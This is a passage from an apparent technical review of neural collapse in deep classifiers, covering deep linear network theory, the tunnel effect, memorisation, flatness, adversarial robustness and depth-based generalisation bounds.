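Under these conditions, each layer multiplies the ratio of traces by about ε²/n^(1/L), where L is the number of layers. The reason is easiest to see when the images are exactly orthonormal:

1. The mean of n vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other has length 1/√n. The network maps this mean to a label vector of length 1, so all the layers together stretch it by √n. Balance divides the stretching equally, which gives n^(1/(2L)) per layer.
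2. All images of a class have the same label, so the network must map their deviations from the class mean to zero. A deviation along a strongly stretched direction would pass from one strong direction to the next and reach the output. The deviations must therefore lie along the weak directions.
3. Each layer multiplies the deviations by ε and the distances between class means by n^(1/(2L)). Squaring both numbers and dividing the first by the second gives ε²/n^(1/L).

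Wang and colleagues tested this on a six-layer network with ε = 0.3, using artificial data with three classes of ten images each. The formula gives a factor of 0.09/1.47, or about 0.06, so each layer should make the ratio about 16 times smaller. The measured values fell between the theorem's upper and lower bounds, which were close together.

The small factor ε comes from the initial weights. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* that when the weight matrices start as rotations scaled by a small number, and the data is suitably standardised, gradient descent changes at most 2K directions of each matrix. The scale of each matrix along the other directions stays at its small starting value, or shrinks further with weight decay.

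Wang and colleagues used this to prove that training can produce the required weights. Their proof applies only when the images are exactly orthonormal and each has as many coordinates as there are images. It also assumes that gradient descent takes extremely small steps and ends at a perfect fit. In this model, training strengthens the directions that separate the classes and never enlarges the rest, so the rate of contraction depends on the starting scale. In the six-layer example, the factor per layer is 0.007 at a scale of 0.1 and 0.17 at a scale of 0.5.

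The theorem also covers between-class discrimination, defined as 1 minus the largest cosine between any two class means. At layer l it is at least

1 − 32(θ + 4δ)(2 − (l + 1)/L)

apart from a term that vanishes as n grows. Here θ measures how far the images are from being orthonormal, and δ how far the last matrix is from balance. With six layers, θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed value rises in equal steps from 0.25 after the first layer to 0.55 after the fifth. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the discrimination itself rises linearly. If the images are exactly orthonormal, the class means are at right angles from the start and the discrimination is already 1 at the input. Wang and colleagues did observe a linear rise in experiments with nearly orthonormal data.

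The theorem doesn't prove the law of He and Su, because the ratio of traces, which it uses, can behave differently from fuzziness, which they use. For orthonormal images, every deviation from a class mean is perpendicular to all the class means. Fuzziness counts only the within-class variation along directions in which the means differ, so it is zero before the first layer and remains zero. The ratio of traces, however, starts at about n and falls at every layer. The theorem therefore describes the removal of variation that a linear classifier could have ignored. He and Su considered nonlinearity essential to their law, because linear maps leave fuzziness roughly unchanged.

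### Linear layers in place of late nonlinear ones

Real images don't meet the theorem's conditions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but each has only 3,072 coordinates, and photographs are far from perpendicular to each other. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the deep linear network as a model of only the late layers, after the early layers have made the classes linearly separable.

One experiment compared two 8-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, both with 1,024 outputs in each hidden layer. One was an ordinary fully connected ReLU network. The other had three fully connected ReLU layers followed by five linear layers. In both networks, linear probes reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training images after the first few layers. The number of directions needed to describe the features rose at first and then fell, much like the estimates of intrinsic dimension in convolutional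 networks. The ratio of traces fell and the discrimination rose through both networks, more smoothly in the one with linear layers.

A linear layer can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't before, so the three nonlinear layers must have already separated the training images. The later layers can then contract the classes without a nonlinearity. Beaglehole and colleagues also found that the weight matrices do most of the contracting, even when rectifiers are present.

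Wang and colleagues also started with two ReLU layers and added either linear or ReLU layers, up to nine layers in total. Both raised test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Extra linear layers don't let the network compute any new functions, so the gain from adding them must come from training the network to a different function. In the networks with added linear layers, the ratio of traces fell at a roughly constant rate, even though the images were not orthonormal and the starting weights were PyTorch's defaults.

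The ImageNet measurements used a pretrained VGG-11. The ratio of traces again fell at a roughly constant rate, and discrimination increased. This extends the pattern to a much larger dataset, but for only one network and not for fuzziness.

### Springs, friction and shaking

Training does not always divide the work equally among the layers. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, trained networks with seven hidden layers on MNIST and measured each layer's progress as the drop in the logarithm of the ratio of traces. They varied the nonlinearity with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope between 0 (an ordinary ReLU) and 1 (a linear layer).

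They also varied the randomness of training in four ways: by corrupting images and labels, by changing the learning rate, by changing the number of images per training step, and by using dropout, which randomly switches off outputs during training. All four had much the same effect:

| Nonlinearity | Randomness | Layers that make most progress |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Late layers |
| Balanced against the randomness | Balanced against the nonlinearity | All layers about equally |
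| Weak | High | Early layers |

Shi and colleagues explain this pattern with a mechanical model of blocks joined in a row by springs. The left end is fixed to a wall, and a pull at the right end stretches the row to a set total length. Each spring's extension represents one layer's progress, and the total length represents the separation the labels require. Friction under the blocks represents the nonlinearity, which they think weakens the training signal on its way back to the early layers. Random shaking represents the randomness of training.

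Without friction, all the springs extend equally. With friction μ, a block stops moving once the spring on its right pulls harder than the one on its left by only μ. If the springs have stiffness k, each ends up longer than the one to its left by μ/k. Friction at each block reduces the force that reaches the next spring toward the wall, so the springs near the wall extend least.

Shaking helps blocks that are stuck to move on. It also pushes them backwards at times, and the model has a separate friction for each direction. When the shaking is very strong, the difference between neighbouring springs approaches (μ_right − μ_left)/(2k). If the leftward friction is greater, this number is negative and the early springs become the longest. For example, take four springs with a total extension of 10, a stiffness of 1, a rightward friction of 1 and a leftward friction of 2:

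| Shaking | Spring 1 | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Just enough to cancel the friction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Very strong | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

Researchers at the University of Basel illustrate the idea with a folding ruler whose left end is pinned down. A slow pull on the right end opens mainly the outer segments, but shaking the ruler during the pull opens all of them about equally.

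The model reproduces both how progress is divided among the layers at the end of training and how that division develops. However, it is an analogy that Shi and colleagues don't derive from the equations of a network. It requires leftward friction to be greater than rightward friction. They justify this by noting that noise builds up as an image passes through the layers, so the late layers receive the noisiest gradients. This is plausible, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate the friction for a particular network.

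If the analogy holds, more noise should move progress towards the early layers. Shi and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on MNIST at a low learning rate, and the late layers made most of the progress. When they added 5% dropout and continued training, the layers shared the progress equally and test accuracy improved. Raising dropout to 30% shifted most of the progress to the early layers and lowered accuracy.

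Equal division also went with the highest accuracy when they varied the learning rate of a fully connected network on MNIST:

| Learning rate | Layers that make most progress | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Late | 91.9% |
| 0.001 | About equal | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | Early | 90.0% |

These are single runs, and the accuracies are low for MNIST, where a linear classifier on the raw pixels reached 92.6% in the comparison by Zarka and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate gave slightly more progress in the late layers than in the early ones, so equal division isn't always best. Shi and colleagues suggest that equal division is linked to accuracy because equal extensions minimise the energy stored in the springs. In the example above, that energy is 12.5 with equal extensions and 15 without shaking. But the model doesn't explain why a network with low "energy" should classify new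 images better.

The results also help explain why He and Su saw such straight lines. They chose the learning rate that gave the best fit to their law, and the learning rate is one of the settings that shift progress between early and late layers. Depending on the settings, a network can therefore fit the same training images with the work divided equally or unequally among its layers.

### The tunnel effect

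*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that seem to divide into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the features and add little accuracy.

They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes. They then fitted a linear probe to each layer and defined the start of the tunnel as the layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. They also report the results for a stricter threshold of 98%:

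| Network | Dataset | Layer at 95% | Layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

More than half of VGG-19's layers belong to the tunnel. The boundary is less clear in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where raising the threshold by three percentage points moves the boundary by nine layers.

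Inside the tunnel of the VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the clusters contracted towards their centres and the centres moved apart. The number of directions with substantial variance dropped to about the number of classes. This drop happened within the first 75 steps of training, and afterwards the tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's. Still, accuracy fell considerably when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values. The final classifier therefore depends on what the later layers have learned, even though they may add little accuracy.

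Adding layers to a fully connected network only lengthened its tunnel, which always began at the fourth layer. Training on fewer classes generally made the tunnel longer, while the number of training images made little difference in VGG-19. Shorter VGGs trained from scratch were about as accurate as the full network, as long as they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

The tunnel made the features less useful for classifying images from other datasets. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, the probe was most accurate on the last layer before the tunnel, and its accuracy then fell as the features spanned fewer directions. The same happened when they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, and their probe accuracy began to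 fall at a later layer.

In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. After the first stage, its accuracy on the first five classes was 92.0%. They then took the extractor from the end of the second stage and fitted a new linear classifier for the first five classes. Its accuracy was 74.4% when it used the extractor's output directly, but only 56.1% when the features first passed through the tunnel from the first stage. The tunnel had therefore discarded much of the information about the first five classes that a linear classifier could still use in the extractor's output.

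Swapping the tunnels from the two stages changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that the tunnel compresses features similarly whatever the classes are, as long as the number of classes is the same. A tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on a task with more classes.

Wang and colleagues accept the tunnel effect and see it as a reason not to make networks too deep if they will have to handle kinds of images they weren't trained on. To try to improve accuracy on such images, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with one to five extra layers before the classifier, removed these layers, and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 to the features from the remaining layers. With more extra layers, these features were less contracted and CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher. The extra layers seem to take over part of the contraction, so removing them recovers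 some of the accuracy on other kinds of images.

### Whether the measures explain the disagreement

Equal progress and a tunnel seem to contradict each other, but one network can show both. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, while fuzziness can keep falling by the same factor. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions along one coordinate, with the same spread. The fuzziness starts at 4, and each of eight layers halves it. The accuracy of the best linear probe then follows from the Gaussian distribution:

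| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzziness | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Probe accuracy | 69% | 76% | 84% | 92% | 98% | 99.8% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

By the 95% rule, the tunnel starts at layer 4, even though every layer halves the fuzziness. The same pattern appears in practice in the 8-layer CIFAR-10 networks of Wang and colleagues, where probes were almost perfect on the training images after a few layers while the ratio of traces kept falling.

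Different measures don't explain everything, though. If a deeper network reaches the same final fuzziness in equal steps, each step must be smaller, and the probes should need more layers to reach 95%. In the example, spreading the same total reduction over 16 layers would move the start of the tunnel from layer 4 to layer 7. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel started at layer 4 however deep they made the network. That would fit equal steps only if the steps stayed the same size as depth increased, so that deeper networks contracted their classes further. Wang and colleagues report roughly this for their networks with added linear layers. But He and Su's 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than their 8-layer ones, so the steps in the deeper networks must have been smaller.

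Some late layers make no progress even by a measure of contraction. In a 20-layer ReLU network, Shi and colleagues found that the ratio of traces stopped improving between layers 14 and 18 and got slightly worse. They removed all hidden layers after the 13th and trained a new linear classifier on the output, which reached a test accuracy of 89.6%. Retraining the whole shortened network raised this to 90.1%. The layers in this range did not separate or contract the classes, so they fit neither the law of equal progress nor the description of a tunnel that compresses.

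## Whether contraction on training images carries over to new images

The late layers of a network can pull the training images of a class together whether or not this helps the network classify new images. Papyan and colleagues argued that it does help, listing better generalisation among the benefits of neural collapse. They also suggested that collapse explains why further training helps a network that already labels every training image correctly.

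Collapse could be necessary for generalisation, meaning that every network that does well on new images has collapsed, or sufficient, meaning that every collapsed network does well. It could also merely be correlated with accuracy, for example because longer training increases both. An experiment that tests one of these claims often doesn't settle the others.

### Accuracy from zero training error to the end of training

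Papyan and colleagues compared each network's test accuracy when its training error first reached zero with its accuracy at the end of training. These are the results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

| Dataset | Network | At zero training error | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 87.85% | 88.65% | +0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 88.72% | 89.44% | +0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 91.14% | 91.19% | +0.05 |
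| ImageNet | VGG | 47.26% | 50.12% | +2.86 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 65.41% | 64.45% | −0.96 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 65.04% | 62.38% | −2.66 |

Across all seven datasets, accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50. Three networks, one on ImageNet and two on STL-10, gained almost 3 points each. The mean change for the other 18 networks was about 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet classified 72 more of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the DenseNet five more.

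For each network, Papyan and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest final test error, which favours the end of training. The best of many runs is usually partly lucky, and here the luck raises only the final accuracy. They also cut the learning rate tenfold twice during training. If a cut came after the training error had reached zero, it could have raised accuracy by itself.

In these results, further collapse correlates weakly with accuracy. It is not enough to improve accuracy, because the classes also kept contracting in the three networks that became less accurate. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* claims, more cautiously, that collapse helps a classifier generalise if the features themselves generalise. It does not explain why the features of a new image should land near those of its class.

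### Train collapse and test collapse

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that researchers often discussed neural collapse without making clear whether they meant training images or new ones. They considered only the contraction within classes and defined three versions of it:

- **Train collapse:** as training continues indefinitely, the features of all training images of a class converge to one point, with a different point for each class.
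- **Weak test collapse:** the features of every new image converge to one of K points, but not necessarily to the point for its own class.
- **Strong test collapse:** the features of every new image converge to the point for its correct class, meaning the most probable class for that image.

Both kinds of test collapse must occur for training sets of any size. This makes the strong kind unattainable in practice, because a network trained on only ten images would have to map every new image to the right point, and its features would then yield the best possible classifier.

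Weak test collapse is possible. One could add layers that replace the last-layer features with a list of K numbers that has a 1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. New images would then have only K possible feature vectors, but the network would make the same mistakes as before. Hui and colleagues think ordinary networks are unlikely to do this, because it requires mapping a continuous range of images to a few isolated points.

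So neither train collapse nor weak test collapse is sufficient for generalisation. A network can collapse perfectly on its training images and guess at random on all others. Strong test collapse would be sufficient, but it doesn't happen. None of the three is necessary. A network that sees each training image at most once doesn't fit the images closely enough to collapse, yet earlier experiments found that such networks can be as accurate as ones trained to zero error.

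Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps, or about 205 passes through the data. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. To measure weak test collapse, they sorted the test features into ten clusters without using the labels. The spread around the cluster centres was smaller than the spread around the true class means, but it didn't approach zero either.

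Test collapse was also absent with VGG and DenseNet networks and on four other datasets. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also found no test collapse with different training settings.

A network can classify new images well without test collapse. Suppose the training means of ten classes form a regular simplex and lie at distance 1 from their centre. Any two means are then 1.49 apart, so the nearest-class-mean rule is correct for every new image within 0.74 of its own class mean. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance on the test images could therefore be as high as 0.55 without a single error. The lack of test collapse shows that new images contract less than training images, but it doesn't show that contraction is useless for classifying them.

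### More images, less train collapse

Hui and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, stopping each when its training loss reached 10⁻⁶. Networks trained on more images were more accurate and clustered test images of the same class more tightly, but they clustered training images of the same class less tightly. A VGG-11 on FashionMNIST showed the same pattern.

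In this comparison, collapse on the training images is negatively correlated with accuracy on new images. But this correlation may appear only because training stopped after a finite time. Hui and colleagues expect that if training continued indefinitely, the variation within each class of training images would reach zero for every size of training set. The size of the training set would then affect only the variation within each class of test images.

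They also warn against concluding that tighter test classes cause better generalisation. If the features of new images vary a lot within each class, the network's decisions will be noisy, so any network with a lower test error probably has tighter test classes. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of train collapse either, because the networks learned from different numbers of images. It does show that networks can rank differently by contraction on training images and on new images.

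### Collapse on random labels

Networks trained on random labels provide a clearer test of whether contraction on training images is sufficient for generalization. Zhu and colleagues, who analysed the unconstrained features model, replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one, then trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet-18s of several widths. Wider networks made fewer training errors and came closer to collapse, and the largest fitted the random labels completely.

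Such a network can't predict the random label of a new image better than chance, which is 10% here. Collapse on the training images is therefore not sufficient for generalisation, even in ordinary networks with standard training.

Zhu and colleagues found a less extreme example with correct labels. The networks they trained with three different optimizers all collapsed on CIFAR-10, but their test accuracies differed notably. Many different networks can give the training images the same collapsed features and still map new images differently. The researchers conclude that collapse cannot fully explain generalisation, and that explaining it requires studying the layers that compute the features.

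### Memorisation in the late layers

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the internals of VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the labels of some images randomly permuted (half of the images in one experiment). They trained each network without weight decay until it fitted over 99% of the labels or had made 1,000 passes through the data.

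They then measured each layer's manifold capacity, the number of classes per feature that a flat boundary can separate. They measured it for the correctly labelled training images, the test images, and the images with permuted labels. They measured the permuted images twice, grouping them once by the random labels used in training and once by their true classes.

When test accuracy peaked, the network had not yet memorised the random labels. Grouped by those labels, the images had a capacity close to 0.04, the lowest possible value for 50 images per class. Grouped by their true classes, the same images had a capacity that rose with depth and was no different from that of test images. The network also assigned many of them to their true classes, although it was being trained to assign them to the wrong ones.

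By the end of training, the groups formed by random labels had contracted. Their capacity rose abruptly in the late layers, while their radius and dimension fell. In the same layers, the true classes of those images became harder to separate than they had been at the peak. The early layers hardly changed and still arranged the images by their true classes. Results were similar for other networks and other shares of permuted labels.

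To check that the late layers were responsible, Stephenson and colleagues reset the weights of one layer at a time to an earlier point in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer, with the three fully connected layers after it unchanged, restored more than 90% of the best test accuracy reached during training. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation that most of the harm from memorising occurs in the late layers. But it doesn't test whether contracting correctly labelled classes is useful, because the reset removes everything the layer learned since that point, from correct labels as well as wrong ones.

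The gradients help explain why memorisation comes late in training. At the start, the network gives all classes about the same probability, so the first steps strengthen the connection between a class and any feature that is above average in the images with that label. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with half the labels permuted, about 250 images of a class keep their correct label. If a feature is 1 unit above average in each of them, they contribute 250 units to the update. If the feature is randomly 1 unit above or below average in each of the 250 or so other images that carry the same label by chance, their contributions mostly cancel, leaving about √250, or 16 units. The network can fit the mislabelled images only later, when the correctly labelled ones no longer dominate the updates.

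Stephenson and colleagues report that test accuracy declined late in training even on the original, correctly labeled dataset, although less than with permuted labels. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay, which may be one reason most of their networks improved instead.

Networks also memorise individual images that have correct labels. An image's memorisation score is the share of networks that classify it correctly when trained on it, minus the share that do so when trained without it. If these shares are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) compares scores that earlier work had estimated from 4,000 networks with the geometry of a single ResNet-50. This network classified all CIFAR-100 training images correctly, but only 74.3% of the validation images.

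They used the network's output scores to measure how well the training images of an image's own class represent it, compared with how well the whole training set does. Distant images count for little, and images in a dense cluster share their influence so that they don't outweigh isolated ones. Images that depended more on memorisation tended to be less well represented by their own class, with a rank correlation of −0.76 at the best of five distance scales. So even among training images that a network classifies correctly, some fit into their class less well than others, and these tend to be the ones it would have misclassified if it hadn't been trained on them.

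### Generalisation with collapse suppressed

The experiments with random labels rule out sufficiency. To test necessity, one can prevent collapse and see whether accuracy suffers. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For every pair of classes c and c′, they calculated

(V_c + V_c′) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

where V_c is the spread of class c around its mean μ_c. They added up the results, multiplied the sum by 0.001 and subtracted it from the loss. Training then rewarded the network for keeping its classes spread out and their means close together.

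The sum rose steadily after a brief drop, and the angles between the class means moved away from those of a simplex. Validation accuracy averaged about 78% over three runs, the same as in ordinary training, so collapse was not necessary to reach the usual accuracy in this setting.

But 78% is low for CIFAR-10. The network's first layer was designed for much larger images, and Han, Adilova and colleagues used neither data augmentation nor weight decay. When they adapted the first layer and added augmentation, accuracy rose to 94%, but the extra term no longer made the classes spread out. Making the term ten times stronger made training unstable. So they have not shown that a network can reach 94% while this term keeps its classes spread out.

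The result also depends on the measure, V_c, which includes variation in every direction. A network could satisfy the extra term partly by spreading its classes along directions that the final classifier ignores, and the classes might then remain tight in the directions that affect the scores. The changed angles show that the geometry differed from collapse, but not how much the variation grew in the directions that affect the scores.

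Torkamani and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the same extra term. Their measure of how well a class represents an image changed in nearly the same way during training in both cases. This agrees with the conclusion that a network can learn a useful arrangement of images without collapsing.

### Flatness of the loss as an alternative

Han, Adilova and colleagues propose that generalisation depends on flatness instead. A network lies in a flat region of the loss if small changes to its weights hardly raise the training loss. Simple measures of flatness have a problem with scale. Doubling the last-layer weights and halving the features leaves every score unchanged, but it divides the second derivatives of the loss by four, so the network seems flatter. Relative flatness corrects for this:

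κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_{s,s′})

The sum runs over all pairs of last-layer weight vectors, and H_{s,s′} contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to w_s and w_s′. In the example, the products of the weights quadruple, which cancels the change in the derivatives. Despite the name, a lower κ means a flatter loss.

They proved that collapse leads to flatness. Suppose a network with K classes has fully collapsed, every class mean lies at distance M from the overall mean, and the weight vectors are λ times the centred class means. If the class means are also no longer than M, then for large λ, κ is at most about

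λ²K³M⁴ · exp(−λM²K/(K − 1))

With ten classes and M = 1, this bound is 1.5 for λ = 10 and 0.00009 for λ = 20. Without weight decay, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing λ, so κ approaches zero. On this account, collapse is one way to reach a flat region, but other arrangements can too. When the researchers suppressed collapse, relative flatness hardly changed.

Flatness isn't sufficient for generalisation either. The proof uses only the training features, so it applies equally to a network that has collapsed on random labels. Han, Adilova and colleagues acknowledge that flatness helps only if the training features are representative of the features of new images. Much of explaining generalisation would be explaining why this condition holds.

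Their evidence that flatness is necessary comes partly from grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. Its classes began to contract while it was still memorising, but κ dropped only when accuracy on unseen problems began to rise. This correlation in time doesn't show which change causes the other.

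They then changed the loss to reward a high κ, which pushes networks away from flat regions:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy with the reward | Normal accuracy | κ just before removing the reward | κ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 60% | 78% | 2,210 | 1.9 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet-100 | 38% | 43% | 22,213 | 313 |

ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The first accuracy is for networks that kept the reward throughout training. When the researchers removed the reward partway through, accuracy recovered to about its normal level. But at the same time they raised the learning rate, began gradually lowering it from there, and added weight decay, so these changes may explain part of the recovery.

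The reward also does more than make the loss sharp. For a single image with last-layer features h and predicted probabilities p, the version of κ they computed is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σ p_k²)

With two classes, the last factor is 0.5 when the network assigns each class a probability of 50%, but 0.02 when it assigns the correct class 99%. Therefore, rewarding a high κ encourages uncertain predictions and large weights, and either could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to flatness.

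Another experiment in the study contradicts the claim that flatness is strictly necessary for generalisation. When the reward was a tenth as strong, κ stayed high on CIFAR-10, yet accuracy was only slightly below 78%. Limiting the size of the weights more tightly also left κ high, with an accuracy of about 75%. These networks generalised almost normally without a flat loss, although a sharp loss can accompany poor generalisation. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim in its title that neural collapse is unnecessary than to the claim that flatness is necessary.

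### Adversarial examples

Test images come from the same source as the training images. Researchers can test contraction in other directions with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them. Papyan and colleagues claimed that collapse also improves resistance to such changes, but their evidence is again a correlation during training. For each network, they took 100 test images and calculated the size of the smallest change that altered the predicted class, relative to the length of the image vector. This relative size rose during the terminal phase by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks improved far more than the rest.

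Su and colleagues tested networks in the collapsed state. They trained VGGs and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes, well into the terminal phase, and then altered the training images in ten small steps, each in the direction that raised the loss for the correct class. No pixel value could change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

Accuracy on the altered images fell to zero, and their features no longer showed any collapse when grouped by true class. On average, the features had moved from the mean of the true class to nearly the same direction as the mean of the wrongly predicted class. When Su and colleagues aimed the attack at a chosen class, it always succeeded. The means of the resulting groups again had nearly equal angles between them, but the means differed in length and the features within each group remained spread out.

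Random noise of similar size hardly affected the collapse. The difference comes from how the effects of changing individual pixels add up. Suppose a score depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. If each value is randomly raised or lowered by the same small amount, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically √3,072, or about 55, times the effect of changing one value. If every change moves the score in the same direction, the total is 3,072 times that effect. The score therefore changes about 55 times as much in the second case, even though both altered images are equally far from the original.

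Collapse on the training images therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, even to small changes in those images. A collapsed network contracts the differences between training images of the same class and tolerates most random changes, but it can greatly amplify a small change in a few particular directions. A likely reason is that the loss depends only on the training images. If photographs hardly vary in some direction, ordinary training doesn't require the features to stay the same along it.

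The amplification happens in the later layers. In the early layers, Su and colleagues found as much contraction among the altered images as among the originals. The nearest-class-mean rule, applied to early-layer features, classified about 40% of the altered images correctly, while the full network got all of them wrong. But the attack targeted the full network, so an attack aimed at the early layers might defeat this rule too.

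Collapse is not necessary for robustness either. In adversarial training, a network learns from altered images that are recomputed throughout training. These networks did collapse, and the original and altered images formed the same simplex. But TRADES, which trains on the original images and penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and its altered copy, also produces robust networks. In Su and colleagues' experiments, both parts of the TRADES loss approached zero, yet about ten times as much within-class variation remained as after adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex.

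## Predicting test accuracy from the geometry of features

Last-layer features also collapse in networks trained on random labels, so their collapse doesn't show whether a network will classify new images correctly. Researchers have looked for other geometric measures that predict this, with three aims. Some try to use the network and its training data to prove an upper bound on its error on new images. Others measure the features of a set of images and use them to calculate how many of those images the network classifies correctly. A third group compares many trained networks to see whether some measure is higher in the more accurate ones.

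A good bound on test error would explain the most, because it would link the features of the training images to performance on images the network has never seen. Calculating the error from the features of the test images can show which part of the geometry produces errors, but not why new images have that geometry. Ranking networks by a geometric measure shows only a correlation with test accuracy, which could come from some other difference between the networks.

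A useful bound must also be lower for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels, but *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that several aspects of training on CIFAR-10 hardly differ between the two.

### The first layer at which class means are enough

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, look for the difference in the network's intermediate layers. They apply the nearest-class-mean rule to the training images at every layer. The effective depth is the first layer at which the rule's error is no higher than a chosen tolerance ε, or the full depth of the network if no layer meets that tolerance.

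They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 400 channels in every layer. In all networks with at least eight hidden layers, the rule classified nearly all training images correctly from the eighth layer on. Adding layers didn't change the effective depth much, just as it didn't move the start of the tunnel in Masarczyk and colleagues' experiments.

Wrong labels did raise it. These are the results for networks with ten layers of equal width:

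| Dataset | Share of random labels | Tolerance | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% or 25% | 2% | 6 |
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 5 |
| MNIST | 2% | 1% | 10 |

In the last hidden layer, the class means separated the training images whether or not some labels were wrong, so the difference appears only in earlier layers. This agrees with Stephenson and colleagues' finding that networks memorise wrong labels in their late layers. On CIFAR-10, however, the difference is a single layer and depends on the tolerance.

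### A bound from effective depth

Galanti and colleagues turn this difference into a bound on the test error:

1. Split the labelled images into two halves, train a network on the first half and measure its effective depth.
2. Guess an error rate p, for example 10%, and give that share of the second half wrong labels at random.
3. Find the minimal depth, the smallest depth at which any network of this type could separate both halves by their class means, wrong labels included.
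4. If the effective depth is below the minimal depth, the network should have an error of at most about p on new images.

The network's predictions on the second half can be treated as labels, some of them wrong. If more than a share p were wrong, a fairly shallow network would have fitted the first half together with that many wrong labels. Fitting that many wrong labels takes more depth, so the share of wrong predictions should be at most p.

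In full, the bound on the average test error is

P(effective depth ≥ minimal depth) + (1 + α)p + δ₁ + δ₂

where α is a safety margin, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the probabilities that two assumptions fail. One assumption is that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over the images and over the wrong classes. A network that mostly confuses cats with dogs would violate it. The other is that fitting a larger share of wrong labels takes at least as much depth.

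The guess matters a great deal:

| Dataset | Test error | Guesses p | Resulting bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75% | 5%, 7.5%, 10% | 105%, 47.5%, 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.0% | 5%, 15%, 20% | 105%, 75%, 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8% | 40%, 45%, 50% | 66%, 72%, 70% |

If the guess is too low, the effective depth is not below the minimal depth, and the bound can exceed 100%, which makes it useless. The CIFAR-10 network had 16 layers. With 20 layers and a guess of 40%, the bound was 53% and the test error was 26.5%. That bound is loose, but it is below the 90% error of random guessing on ten classes. For the same kinds of networks, five older bounds based on the size of the weights gave values between about 4,000 and 10³⁵, where 1 means 100% error.

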